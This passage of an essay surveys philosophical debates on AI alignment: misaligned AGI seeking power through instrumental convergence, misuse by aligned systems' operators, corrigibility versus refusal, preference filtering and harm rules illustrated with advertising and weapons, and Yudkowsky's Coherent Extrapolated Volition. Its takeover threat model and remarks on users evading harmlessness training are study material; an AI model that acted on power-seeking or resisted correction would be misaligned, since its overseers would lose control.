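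Their argument about misaligned AGI relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as power and resources, are useful for almost any goal. An AGI whose goals differed from ours would have a reason to take control from us, whether it wanted to cure diseases or make paperclips, because we might otherwise get in its way. If it were also able to take control, it might well do so.

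The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may be little more useful than a moderate amount, and that seeking it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be minor for a system far superior to us, and that a goal without limits, such as maximising pleasure, always leaves a use for more resources. Others object that an AGI might follow a collection of habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system worth calling AGI could plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. They consider the argument for power-seeking credible but not established. Even if it fails, they think it would be reckless to create a being that could dominate us when we don't know what it wants, just as we would be alarmed to learn that aliens with superior weapons and unknown intentions were on their way.

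Aligned AGI avoids this danger by doing what its operators want, but the operators may want to dominate everyone else. A small group that controlled such a system could have more power than any government has had. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that misuse on this scale seems to depend on alignment. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with a machine that keeps pursuing its own goals.

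They deny that this apparent dilemma follows from the meaning of "alignment". If an AGI is aligned with a group of people, A, then people outside A are in danger because the system gives their interests no weight. If A contains everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside. An advertising system could at least aim to include everyone, since a sale can benefit both the seller and the buyer. A weapon would have to count the interests of the person it is about to kill. It might still fire under a rule of self-defence that everybody could accept, but it would no longer simply do what its commander wanted. Making A larger also brings in more people's hostile wishes, so a developer might want to filter out some of their preferences.

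Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe other possible ways to prevent an AI takeover without making misuse easier. Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out an elaborate crime. Or it might share its operators' present goals but not adopt their later ones, which would make it harder to use for new schemes. Developers might also give it goals limited in time and place. For example, a torpedo that can attack only within one stretch of sea, and only for an hour, will not try to seize power. But an admiral can still aim it at a hospital ship, so limiting the goal reduces the risk of takeover more than the risk of misuse.

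Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that many current alignment techniques allow fine control over how a model behaves, and that people with enough access can use them to give it new goals, even if its makers had aligned it with everyone. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to a criminal. Training it to be harmless counteracts this, but users keep finding ways around that training. They note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI, the method of training a model on written principles, acknowledged that the method also made it easier to train "pernicious systems".

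An AI that is capable enough might protect people by refusing to take part in misuse. However, customers rarely want an assistant that resists them, and many safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they let people correct them. A system that accepts correction from its makers may also accept a new and worse purpose from someone else. A military drone that could refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd would be safer for the crowd, but its commanders might worry that it would also refuse in battle. If engineers removed its ability to refuse, the crowd would lose the protection it sometimes gets when human soldiers refuse such orders.

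Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they admit that this is speculative and that they examined only a few techniques. Their claim that misuse requires some control over the system is easier to accept than their claim about how much catastrophic risk each technique adds, for which they have little direct evidence. They suggest that the same trade-off may apply to today's systems, with lower stakes. For instance, an advertising program that doesn't do what its owner wants wastes the owner's money, but making it follow the owner's wishes may help the owner take money from customers.

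They do not reject alignment, which may be worth having even if it always makes misuse easier. They favour work on making models behave reliably under attack and on limiting the damage a misaligned model can do. They put particular weight on good governance, because many social measures seem to reduce both dangers. For example, slowing a race between companies or states would help with both, since competitors in a hurry neglect every kind of safety. *The cruel trade off between AI misuse and AI x risk concerns*, a post on LessWrong, describes why some people might race anyway. A laboratory whose members trust themselves and mainly fear misuse by others has a reason to build a powerful defensive AI first, whereas people who mainly fear accidents have a reason to slow down. Rival armies could easily race for the same reason as that laboratory, each regarding itself as the responsible one.

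### The army's tank

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a related problem in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). He imagines an AI that gives tactical advice to an American platoon. The Pentagon bought it to win battles while avoiding unnecessary casualties, but the AI learns human preferences from the lieutenant and sergeants who use it. These users want to win and survive, but differ in their careers, families and willingness to take risks. The ordinary soldiers have their own concerns, and a few hundred enemy fighters and a few thousand civilians are nearby. Miller asks whether the AI should be aligned with its buyer, its most frequent users, the people it affects most or the people most likely to sue.

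One commenter replied that, for now, it is fine to align AI with whoever buys it, even an army that uses it to control tanks. The commenter worried about an AI that a research laboratory builds without needing a buyer, because the laboratory expects the system to have a huge effect on the future. In the commenter's view, that system should do the good things that almost everyone would welcome, such as curing cancer, and should not try to satisfy every human wish for dominance or killing. Miller doubted that people agree on even this much, since many regard death as natural and might see an AI that greatly extended life as evil.

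The commenter has a reasonable point about priorities, since a tank that obeys its owner can destroy a village but can't decide the future of the species. This doesn't show that the tank *should* obey, though, and the villagers have just as much reason to object even if something worse might happen elsewhere. Another online post, *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, also challenges the order of priorities. It argues that people will be able to do serious harm with weaker AI well before more advanced AI can do so through misalignment. If that is right, the buyer's intentions will matter before misalignment does.

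The reply suits a small advertising program better than a tank. If a shop's program recommends one brand of running shoe too often, customers can go elsewhere, and consumer law may be enough to protect them. The reply suits a large advertising system less well, because small effects on millions of people can add up. The two kinds of AI have also become harder to separate since 2022, because laboratories now sell general-purpose models to both businesses and armies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned a model of this kind.

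Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, that AI obey the relevant human authority within the limits of human rights law. The tank's crew could then give orders, but could not order a massacre. Someone else replied that states enforce human rights so weakly that an AI that followed them rigidly would be a radical change. That may be a good reason to want such an AI, but a government that does not intend to respect those rights is unlikely to buy one.

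A different response is that alignment was never supposed to make AI good. Dung separates technical alignment, which gets a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, from ethical alignment, which means choosing the right goals. On this view, an obedient AI that serves a bad purpose is not a failure of alignment. The distinction is sensible, because success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. It also fits what people are likely to buy. Merchants will mostly pay for AI that sells their own goods, and armies for AI that helps them win. But it doesn't follow that developers should sell them whatever they ask for. Developers still have to decide whether to supply a customer who seems likely to use the system for harm.

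### When misuse and misalignment mix

The arguments so far treat misuse and misalignment as separate dangers. A disaster is usually classed as misuse if the people involved wanted it, as misalignment if the AI wanted it and its makers did not, and as an accident if an error caused it against the wishes of those in power. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) doubts that real disasters will fit these categories.

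Grace imagines a businessman, Bob, who is considering buying an AI that plans business strategy and would make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that if enough people buy such systems, the AIs will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. Eventually the AIs devote all the resources in the universe to keeping twenty-first-century businesses thriving. The disaster required both Bob's choice and the AIs' strange values. It resembles misuse because Bob knowingly preferred his business to humanity's long-term future. It also resembles misalignment because the AIs' values shaped the result, and the legislators who left the decision to Bob might call it an accident.

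Advertising can easily produce a small version of this. A merchant might suspect that a sales model exaggerates but never check because they like the revenue. The merchant can blame the model, since El and Zou's models misdescribed products even against instructions. The developer can blame the merchant for ignoring the problem. If Grace is right, each may be correct about the other and still be at fault.

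A targeting system can divide responsibility in the same way, with worse results. A commander may know that a program sometimes mistakes civilians for fighters but use it anyway because it finds targets faster than the staff can. The commander doesn't want the civilians to die, but accepts that some will, and the program's errors determine which ones. Better alignment could reduce those errors, but it would not stop the commander from using the time saved to approve more doubtful attacks.

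Some harms can occur even when every AI system is aligned and nobody misuses one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the example of armies that develop autonomous weapons because each fears that its opponents will. Every weapon might work as intended and every government might want only to defend itself, yet all the countries involved could end up less safe.

The distinction still has some use despite Grace's argument. If a general orders a massacre and the drones carry it out exactly, this is misuse, and improving the drones' intent alignment would not help the victims. The distinction is less helpful in more ordinary cases, where a buyer tolerates a fault because it is profitable or convenient. Those cases require both fixing the machine and restraining its owner.

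## Should every human preference count, even when it harms others?

Some of the people an AI system affects will want others to suffer, and many more will want things they can get only by making someone else worse off. If the system is meant to take account of everyone it affects, its developers have to decide whether these preferences should count alongside everyone else's.

Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total benefit, gives the simplest answer, which is that every preference counts. In its preference-based version, people benefit when they get what they want. Equally strong wishes have equal weight whoever holds them and whatever they are for, so a sadist's wish to watch someone suffer would count as much as an equally strong wish for lunch.

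### The case for counting everything

Counting every preference, even harmful ones, is more reasonable than it sounds. It gives nobody's wishes extra weight because of who they are. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought that morality requires giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests. Ignoring part of what someone wants seems to treat that person as less than a full member of society.

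Counting every preference also means that nobody has to decide which ones to exclude. Authorities who made that decision have often excluded the wishes of gay people and religious dissenters. The governments in Ball and Hackemann's paper censor models with the same methods that developers use to make them safe. Someone who distrusts those governments or developers may prefer a rule that doesn't let them choose which preferences count.

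Even if a harmful wish counts, the harm to others can also outweigh it. If a torturer would gain 5 units of satisfaction and the victim would lose 100, the total is −95, so the torturer doesn't get his way. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadistic one. On his view, sadism disgusts us because sadists do harm, which the sum already counts as the victim's loss.

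Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, sets out this defence and argues that it fails when enough people share the harmful wish. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Suppose that expelling ten people would cost each of them 1,000 units of welfare, and that every prejudiced citizen would gain 1. The total gain exceeds the total loss once there are more than 10,000 such citizens. Giving prejudice a tenth of its normal weight only raises that threshold to 100,000, and a weight of zero is the only one that rules out the expulsion however many prejudiced citizens there are.

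Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic. He said that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that the desire outweighed their suffering, and that ordinary moral intuitions are a poor guide to situations that never occur. But even weak preferences can add up to outweigh a victim's suffering if enough people hold them, and such large numbers are now realistic. A video that humiliates one teenager can mildly amuse several million viewers. A recommendation system that added up everyone's enjoyment might well promote it.

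Chang also points to decisions in which a hostile wish need only tip the balance, such as whether dislike of foreigners should count as a reason to use military force against them. If it should, an AI system advising on an air strike would have to count the public's pleasure in the enemy's humiliation as a benefit. The law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell suggest that refusing to satisfy such wishes may change them, which would raise welfare in the long run. This makes the case against persecution depend on whether the persecutors' wishes are likely to change, but most of us would oppose persecution even if they never did.

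The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem. Imagine a poor person with 2 units of welfare and a rich person with 10. In one future, the government taxes the rich person to help the poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for fun. Both people end up with 7 units in either future. Someone who sees only these numbers cannot tell the two futures apart, and neither can an AI system that learns only from satisfaction scores.

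Sen and Williams (1982) also help to answer the point about neutrality. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, they complain that utilitarianism treats people as the places where satisfaction happens, much as a study of national petrol consumption treats petrol tanks. Weighing all wishes equally is therefore different from treating all people as equals. If a society expels someone because enough of their neighbours would enjoy it, that person can reasonably feel that society has failed to treat them as an equal.

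### Filters on malice

*Preference laundering* means removing some preferences before adding up the rest. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi wanted to remove antisocial preferences, which are desires for another person's loss. He listed "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". People do have such preferences. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games in which players make others worse off even when doing so leaves them worse off too.

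Harsanyi took general goodwill to be the reason for caring about other people's preferences. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. The spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, and their wishes for food, company and a quiet life still count in full, but their hostile preferences don't count. This answers the worry about neutrality well, because the rule applies to everyone's spite equally.

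In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls reached a similar result without relying on Harsanyi's objection to the motive behind such preferences. He thought that people who enjoy seeing others deprived of liberty have no claim to that enjoyment, because they could get it only by breaking principles they would accept in a fair agreement. For Rawls, it makes no difference how many people share the pleasure or how strongly they feel it.

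The AI researcher Stuart Russell brought Harsanyi's argument into AI in *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. He expresses concern for others as a number. Suppose Alice's overall satisfaction is her own well-being plus *c* times Bob's:

satisfaction = *a* + *c* × *b*

If *c*, the weight Alice gives Bob's wellbeing, is positive, she likes him to do well. If it is −0.5, she gains 5 units whenever Bob loses 10, and a machine that served her faithfully would look for ways to hurt him. Russell is willing to have designers disregard this negative concern, which means replacing −0.5 with 0.

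Envy is harder to deal with. Suppose Alice doesn't want Bob to suffer but dislikes falling behind him, and loses *e* units of satisfaction for each unit of the gap between them. Her satisfaction is then *a* − *e* × (*b* − *a*), or (1 + *e*) × *a* − *e* × *b*. Bob's well-being is again multiplied by a negative number, so mathematically her envy works just like malice. Russell is more hesitant about removing envy and pride, because people's concern with how they compare to others affects so much of ordinary life. A lot of advertising also appeals to that concern. If a car advertisement promises that the neighbours will be jealous, a machine with a strict filter would have to disregard part of the buyer's satisfaction with the car.

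### Filters on other people's business

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between *personal* preferences for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity and *external* preferences about what other people should get. His example is a law school that admits only white students. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences.

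He called counting the others "double counting". Suppose Ann and Ben would each gain 10 units from getting the last place at the school, and five strangers would each gain 1 unit if it did not go to someone of Ann's race. If the strangers' preferences count, Ann loses to Ben by 15 to 10. Ben would gain no more from the place than she would, so she loses only because of what people with no stake in the outcome think of her race.

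The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out the strangers' wishes is "undercounting", since it denies those people an equal say. Chang agrees that the label "double counting" doesn't show that such wishes should be left out, because we use it only if we have already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that the phrase only summarised his argument. His fuller argument used the example of a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarianism begins by counting everybody's preferences equally, so a utilitarian can't be neutral about the Nazi's wish.

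Even this may overstate the point, since a utilitarian could consistently think the Nazi wrong and still give his wish weight. But as Chang observes, such a utilitarian would partly turn into a pollster, acting on theories because they are popular, even while believing them false. An AI system that learned how to act from opinion surveys would be in much the same position.

Dworkin's filter removes kind wishes as well as cruel ones. A man who bears no ill will to anybody, but is happiest when members of his own race succeed, can still tip a decision against everyone else if his preference counts. Harsanyi at first counted preferences based on affection for family and friends, but later agreed with Dworkin that they should be excluded. Excluding them is easier to accept in public policy than in private life. In decisions about war, a soldier's wish to come home alive would count, but the wish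 of millions of compatriots for the soldier to come home would not.

Chang thinks that Dworkin disregards too many of the wishes people have about their own lives. If someone enjoys recycling because of their political convictions, Dworkin's theory seems to disregard that enjoyment, so a planner could discourage the recycling as a waste of time. Chang would count moral convictions when they guide a person's own conduct, but not when that person wants to impose them on others. This rule is workable for an AI assistant, which would help a vegetarian plan dinner but would not cancel a flatmate's meat order on the vegetarian's behalf.

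Another option is to count every preference but not judge its importance by its strength. Sen and Williams imagine that Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. His preference about his own reading might matter more, even though it is weaker, because that choice is his to make. In the same volume, the economist James Mirrlees, who defends utilitarian methods, would ignore some distress of this kind when A could simply decide not to be unhappy.

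### Laundering and its grounds

Dworkin and Harsanyi both need a reason for discarding preferences beyond disapproving of them. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), Goodin offers five such reasons, which he tries to find within people's own preferences.

Goodin gives several reasons for disregarding some preferences. People's choices can differ from what they want, for instance when they lack information or are swayed by how the options are presented. People may also agree to stop meddling if others do the same. Some have preferences about their preferences, like a gossip who wishes she didn't enjoy it. Others have wishes that they don't admit to but that their plans imply. For example, a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt usually has plans that require being alive next year. The last reason, which comes from Harsanyi, is that we consult people's wishes out of sympathy,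 and sympathy gives us no reason to honour cruel ones.

Goodin also argues that the sadist's own wishes count against sadism. In his view, a sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because society recognises that people have a dignity which dogs lack. So the sadist's pleasure depends on a public policy of respecting human dignity, whatever the sadist demands. This is ingenious, but a sadist could want society to respect everybody except their own victim. Harsanyi's argument is better because it doesn't depend on the sadist's wishes opposing sadism.

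Goodin also distinguishes *input filters*, which keep a wish out of the calculation, from *output filters*, which forbid certain results whatever the calculation favors. Legal rights are mostly output filters. In an AI system, giving spite no weight in the objective would be an input filter, and a rule against helping to plan a massacre would be an output filter. Goodin prefers input filters because a government that weighs its citizens' wish to degrade a minority insults that minority, even if a right then stops the government from acting on it.

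Input filters are hard to apply in practice because they require knowledge of motives. Dworkin defended rights partly because votes don't show how much of a preference is personal and how much is external. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer doesn't show this either. A user who wants help getting a colleague dismissed may be spiteful or may have a real grievance, and a spiteful user has good reason to claim one. Output filters avoid this problem because they concern what the system does to the colleague.

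The best-known basis for an output filter is the *harm principle* in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may rightfully use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others", and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. The principle covers when society may interfere and is not a ban on all harm, but it suggests a simple rule for machines: satisfy people's wishes, whatever their motives, unless doing so would harm someone else without that person's consent.

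A rule against harming others fits a wider move in AI ethics away from serving the user alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that come from fair deliberation. A bar on harm is an obvious candidate for one of those principles, but it may not give acceptable results for both advertising and weapons.

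### A seller with no ill will

Suppose an AI system can run honest or manipulative advertisements for a seller. Manipulative ones bypass or exploit a person's judgement instead of informing it. Three users will see the advertisements. The numbers are invented, and zero is how well off everyone would be without advertising.

| Option | Seller | Each of three users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advertisements | 2 | 1 | 5 |
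| Manipulative advertisements | 9 | −1 | 6 |

A system that adds up every preference chooses manipulation, by 6 to 5. Filtering out malicious preferences doesn't change this, because the seller isn't malicious. The seller wants money and would be just as pleased if the users gained from the deal. Dworkin's filter doesn't change it either, since wanting money for oneself is a personal preference.

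Goodin's point about misleading choices helps with measurement. A system that counted every purchase as a satisfied wish might record a gain of 1 for each manipulated user, for a total of 12. Correcting for the manipulation brings the total back to 6, which is still more than 5. The rule against harming people without their consent gives a different result. Manipulative advertisements leave three people worse off than no advertisements would, without their consent, so the system must run the honest ones.

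A defender of counting every preference could fairly answer that the table leaves out some losses. Manipulated customers become suspicious of honest sellers too, and if that does more than 1 unit of harm in total, honesty scores higher without any rule. This may often be true, but a system run by the seller would probably underestimate these losses, because they are spread over many people and hard to measure, while the seller's revenue appears in the accounts the same day.

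Kaplow and Shavell object from the opposite direction, arguing that any principle of fairness that gives weight to something besides people's welfare must sometimes make everyone worse off. In the switch from honest advertisements, the seller gains 7 units and the users lose 6 in total. If the seller then paid each user 2 units, the seller would have 3 and each user 1, which leaves the seller better off than under honest advertising and no user worse off. A flat ban would prevent this arrangement. Chang replies to this type of argument by letting people waive their rights, so the fairness rule no longer applies if everyone affected prefers another outcome. The words "without consent" allow the same exception here.

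With manipulation, though, the seller and the users probably couldn't make this bargain. The seller earns 9 units only because the users misjudge the product. Users who understood the trick well enough to agree to it would mostly stop falling for it, and the seller would lose the 9 units. Consent is therefore a better safeguard against manipulation than against factory noise, which can continue after the neighbours accept payment.

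### An attacker with more to lose

Suppose an attacker is about to assault two people without justification, and an AI system controls a weapon that could stop him. If the system holds fire, he gains 4 and each defender loses 5. If it strikes, he loses 10 and the defenders lose nothing.

| Option | Attacker | Each of two defenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 4 | −5 | −6 |
| Strike | −10 | 0 | −10 |

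Adding everything up favours holding fire, because −6 is better than −10. Most people would find this perverse, because the attacker created the danger but is spared on the grounds that stopping him would hurt him more than he would hurt either victim.

The result also depends on how many people he attacks. With three defenders, holding fire would give a total of −11, so the system would strike. It seems odd that two innocent people should have to endure an assault from which three would be rescued. A utilitarian could add that attackers who expect no resistance will attack again. If a strike would deter one further assault of the same kind, striking gives a total of −10, compared with −12 for holding fire twice. Deterrence is a serious reason to strike, but it makes the defenders' protection depend on whether other attackers are watching, so two people alone on an island with their attacker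 would still have to endure the assault.

If the attacker wants land or money, a malice filter again removes nothing. If he acts from pure hatred, the filter deletes his gain of 4, and the two options tie at −10. They also tie if we delete his gain because we decide that stolen goods don't count. Filtering the attacker's gains can never make the strike come out ahead in this example, because the strike is counted against for frustrating his wish to stay alive, which is neither malicious nor external.

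The simple rule against harm does no better. The strike harms the attacker, who hasn't consented, so the rule forbids it. If the rule also covered harm that the system allows, it would forbid holding fire too, and the system would have no permissible option.

Mill's own principle doesn't have this defect, because it permits using power against people to prevent harm to others. To match it, the rule for machines needs a clause on liability to defensive force, under which someone who poses an unjust threat loses their protection against the proportionate force needed to stop it. The system may then strike an attacker unless a warning would be enough, but a child standing next to the attacker keeps their protection.

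A filter that removes only malicious preferences would not exclude manipulative advertising or armed assault, since the advertiser and the attacker may each be acting for gain. A simple ban on harm would exclude both, but it would also forbid defensive strikes. The liability clause, which allows harm only to people who have lost their protection against it, would sometimes permit a defending army to strike. It would not permit an advertiser to manipulate shoppers, who have threatened nobody and done nothing else to lose that protection.

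The clause is hard to apply in practice. The example stipulates that the attacker is in the wrong, but in most wars each side says this about the other. An army's AI system will usually rely on the army's account of who started the war, so two opposing systems could follow the same clause and both open fire. Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about whether a conscript on the unjust side is liable in the same way as a willing aggressor.

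### Who decides what counts

Any filter on preferences gives power to whoever sets it. A company could classify criticism of its products as malice, and a government could classify a protest as harm. Goodin replies that his method is gentler than most paternalism. It disregards certain demands without forcing anyone to do anything, and most of his grounds for disregarding them appeal to what the same people want on reflection. He adds that officials who get it wrong have to face the voters. Developers of AI systems don't, so this part of his reply doesn't apply to them without some substitute for elections.

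Choosing not to filter preferences is also a decision. In the example of the prejudiced majority, a developer who counts every preference has decided that ten people may lose their homes if enough others dislike them. Distrust of censors is therefore no reason to think that a system without filters is neutral, though this doesn't show that any particular filter is safe. Distrust of censors does give some reason to prefer short, public rules about conduct to secret judgements about users' motives.

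People will also filter out some of their own harmful preferences if they are asked in front of others. Goodin cites observers of Thai village meetings who found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the community's interests came to matter more during the discussion. People find it hard to defend a purely selfish or spiteful demand in front of those who would suffer from it. AI developers mostly collect preferences by having individuals rate replies in private. Asking people which advertisement they would click on may well produce different training data from asking which advertisements a machine should be allowed to show their neighbours.

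### Where harm begins

A rule that excludes harmful preferences is unclear unless it defines harm, because almost everything people do affects somebody. Mill accepted that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from the losers' disappointment, but thought society should object only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery. On that view, honest advertising doesn't wrong a rival firm, however many customers the firm loses.

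But Mill's way of defining harm is partly circular. He described the private sphere as conduct that doesn't damage other people's interests, then narrowed those interests to the ones that ought to count as rights. Goodin points out that this doesn't help anyone who hoped to use the private sphere to work out which rights people have. A system that bars harm therefore needs a list of protected interests, and people will argue about what belongs on it. Nearly everyone would include a person's life, but an interest in not seeing irritating advertisements is much more doubtful.

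Advertising also makes harm difficult to measure, because it may change the preferences we would use to measure it. In the volume that Sen and Williams edited, Mirrlees asks whether advertising changes people's tastes or only their knowledge of their tastes, and how anyone could tell. A user who has learned to want a gadget may sincerely report that buying it was a gain. Mirrlees thinks that many preferences are firm enough to use and others are not, and that people can be wrong about what is good for them even when nothing will change their minds.

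The result can also depend on what we compare the harm with. Suppose the manipulative advertisements left each user half a unit better off, because the product was fairly good even though users bought it for bad reasons. Nobody is harmed compared with no advertising, so the bar on harm would allow the manipulation, but each user has lost half a unit compared with honest advertising. Anyone who would object even if users had lost nothing is objecting to the manipulation itself, which a rule about harm does not cover.

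## Would reflection or fair agreement rule out advertising and weapons?

To filter preferences or prohibit harm, somebody has to write down what is excluded. Two other approaches are meant to avoid the need for such a list. The first relies on people's *idealised preferences*, meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought harder, in the hope that these would not include cruel and foolish wishes. The second relies on principles that people could agree on under fair conditions, even if their values never converge.

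### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the most ambitious attempt to build AI around idealised preferences. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his *volition*, and proposes that a superintelligent AI start from the volition of humanity as a whole.

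The AI would model people's minds to work out what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Growing up together matters because people change their minds through contact with others, and someone who reflected alone might reach very different conclusions. The AI would then act on the wishes these improved people share.

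It couldn't predict all this with certainty, so Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how much to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short.

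In a darker example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. If the AI finds that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This excludes Fred's malicious wish, as Harsanyi's filter would, without anyone having listed malice as forbidden. But it works only because Fred already wants to hate less. If he were proud of his hatred and wished it were stronger, the procedure might make him more dangerous.

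Yudkowsky would combine people's wishes by giving more weight to those that are strong and consistent, so 10% of humanity with a firm view might block 60% with a weak and confused one. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to bring one about. Later in the same essay, he has second thoughts about building these rules into the first version, because they could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to undo. He wants a starting procedure that can replace itself if humanity's volition favours something else.

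Yudkowsky's main reason for the scheme is that programmers have no special right to decide for everyone. People once accepted slavery as normal, and we may be making comparable mistakes. He asks what advice terrorists would give to an atheist programmer whom they could not convert. They would tell him to work out what he would think if he knew more, rather than trust his present opinions. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow the same advice himself.

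### When reflective people still disagree

When people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI is supposed to leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide. If the results are too chaotic to use, it must call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely".

How often this would happen depends on whether reflection leads people to agree. There is some reason to expect it would, since many disputes rest partly on factual mistakes, and people who dread what others might want are judging it by a moral sense that those others presumably share. But even Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that there is a single moral theory everyone would find.

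*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. Neither has obviously made a mistake that more knowledge would correct. The hunter-gatherer might come to care about the puzzle after twenty years at a university, but the computer scientist might equally come to care about hunting after twenty years in the forest. The extrapolation procedure must therefore specify which experiences count as learning, and people disagree about that. One adviser would send a troubled person to study probability, another would send them to church, and each would believe their own advice had made the person wiser.

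Checking the answer is also hard. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and either allow it or stop it. He notes that an American of 1800 shown the year 2000 would have been appalled by much of it, including things we regard as progress. A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong, but if horror doesn't count against the result, it is hard to say what would.

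### Would informed people keep the advertisements?

Suppose a social network costs 60 units a year to run for each user. Advertisements matched to the page someone is reading bring in 40 units, while advertisements based on tracking that person bring in 60. A user who wants to avoid tracking must pay the missing 20. Maya would pay up to 5 units to avoid it and Tom up to 50, so Maya keeps the tracking and Tom pays. Now suppose Maya learns that tracking leads her to waste an extra 30 units a year on things she regrets buying. She should then pay too, since paying 20 would spare her a loss of 35.

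These figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends on facts about each user, and that two fully informed people can disagree without either being confused. A company could respect both by offering both versions. But this isn't entirely fair, because even a fully informed student with no spare money may accept tracking that she would pay to avoid if she were richer.

People often tell pollsters that they dislike being tracked for advertising, but they also often keep using free services that track them. Neither shows what they would prefer if they were well informed. Asking only whether people like targeted advertisements leaves out what the advertisements fund. Few respondents know how much tracking adds to a service's income, and many users have never seen a price for the same service without tracking. A better survey would give people both figures, explain what the company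 does with their data, and then charge them the fee or show them the advertisements, depending on their choice.

Advertising also affects the preferences that the extrapolation starts from. Yudkowsky's procedure allows for this in principle, because it counts only the desires that a person would want it to count. It could leave out a craving that someone resents an advertisement for giving them, but keep the desire for running shoes of someone who is grateful to have discovered them.

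A company should not treat any of this as permission to guess what its users would want. Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too inclined to interfere. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. The same should apply when an advertiser tells complaining users that they would want the advertisements if they understood the economics.

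### Does reflection lead to pacifism?

Reflection would probably remove many reasons for war. People who learned that a rumoured attack was false would have no reason to strike first, and others might be ashamed of wanting revenge. But someone who shoots at soldiers to stop them from massacring a town may hate nobody, and may still be glad to have fired years later, knowing all the facts. A pacifist who knows the same facts may still believe that killing is always wrong. Reflection seems likely to lead many people to accept limited defensive force and some to pacifism, and there is no agreed way to show that either group has reasoned badly.

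Yudkowsky's rules of thumb do not handle this disagreement well. If blocking an action takes less agreement than carrying it out, a firm pacifist minority might be able to stop an AI from firing. But if the AI controls the town's only defence, holding fire lets the massacre happen. If we describe firing as preventing the massacre, the rules give a different result. Somebody has to decide which description the AI should use, and that decision may determine whether the town survives.

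Yudkowsky says that his starting procedure would not mention whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine, a region the two countries repeatedly fought over. Leaving this open is sensible for a superintelligence that could keep the peace while people made up their minds. An ordinary French targeting system cannot do that. If German troops cross the border, waiting for French and German wishes to converge means not helping to stop them.

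### Principles that opponents can accept

Gabriel, who distinguished preferences from values as possible targets for alignment, doesn't think finding the true moral theory would solve the problem. Someone who found it still couldn't rely on evidence and argument to convince everyone else, so building it into powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who weren't convinced. He looks instead for principles that people with different outlooks could accept for their own reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. For example, one person may oppose torture because they believe human life is sacred, and another because they think torture makes a society miserable.

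Human rights are a plausible starting point, since many traditions support them. Gabriel warns that the widest support is for rights that forbid acts such as violence against the person. These rights don't give an AI goals to pursue, and rights that would, such as a right to health care, have less support. People may also agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. When Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents on AI ethics in 2019, privacy was one of five principles that kept appearing, but interpretations of the principles differed. An advertiser and a privacy campaigner can both endorse privacy while disagreeing about whether tracking violates it. Such agreement would probably exclude fraudulent advertisements and the deliberate slaughter of civilians, but would leave most ordinary advertising and most decisions in war unsettled.

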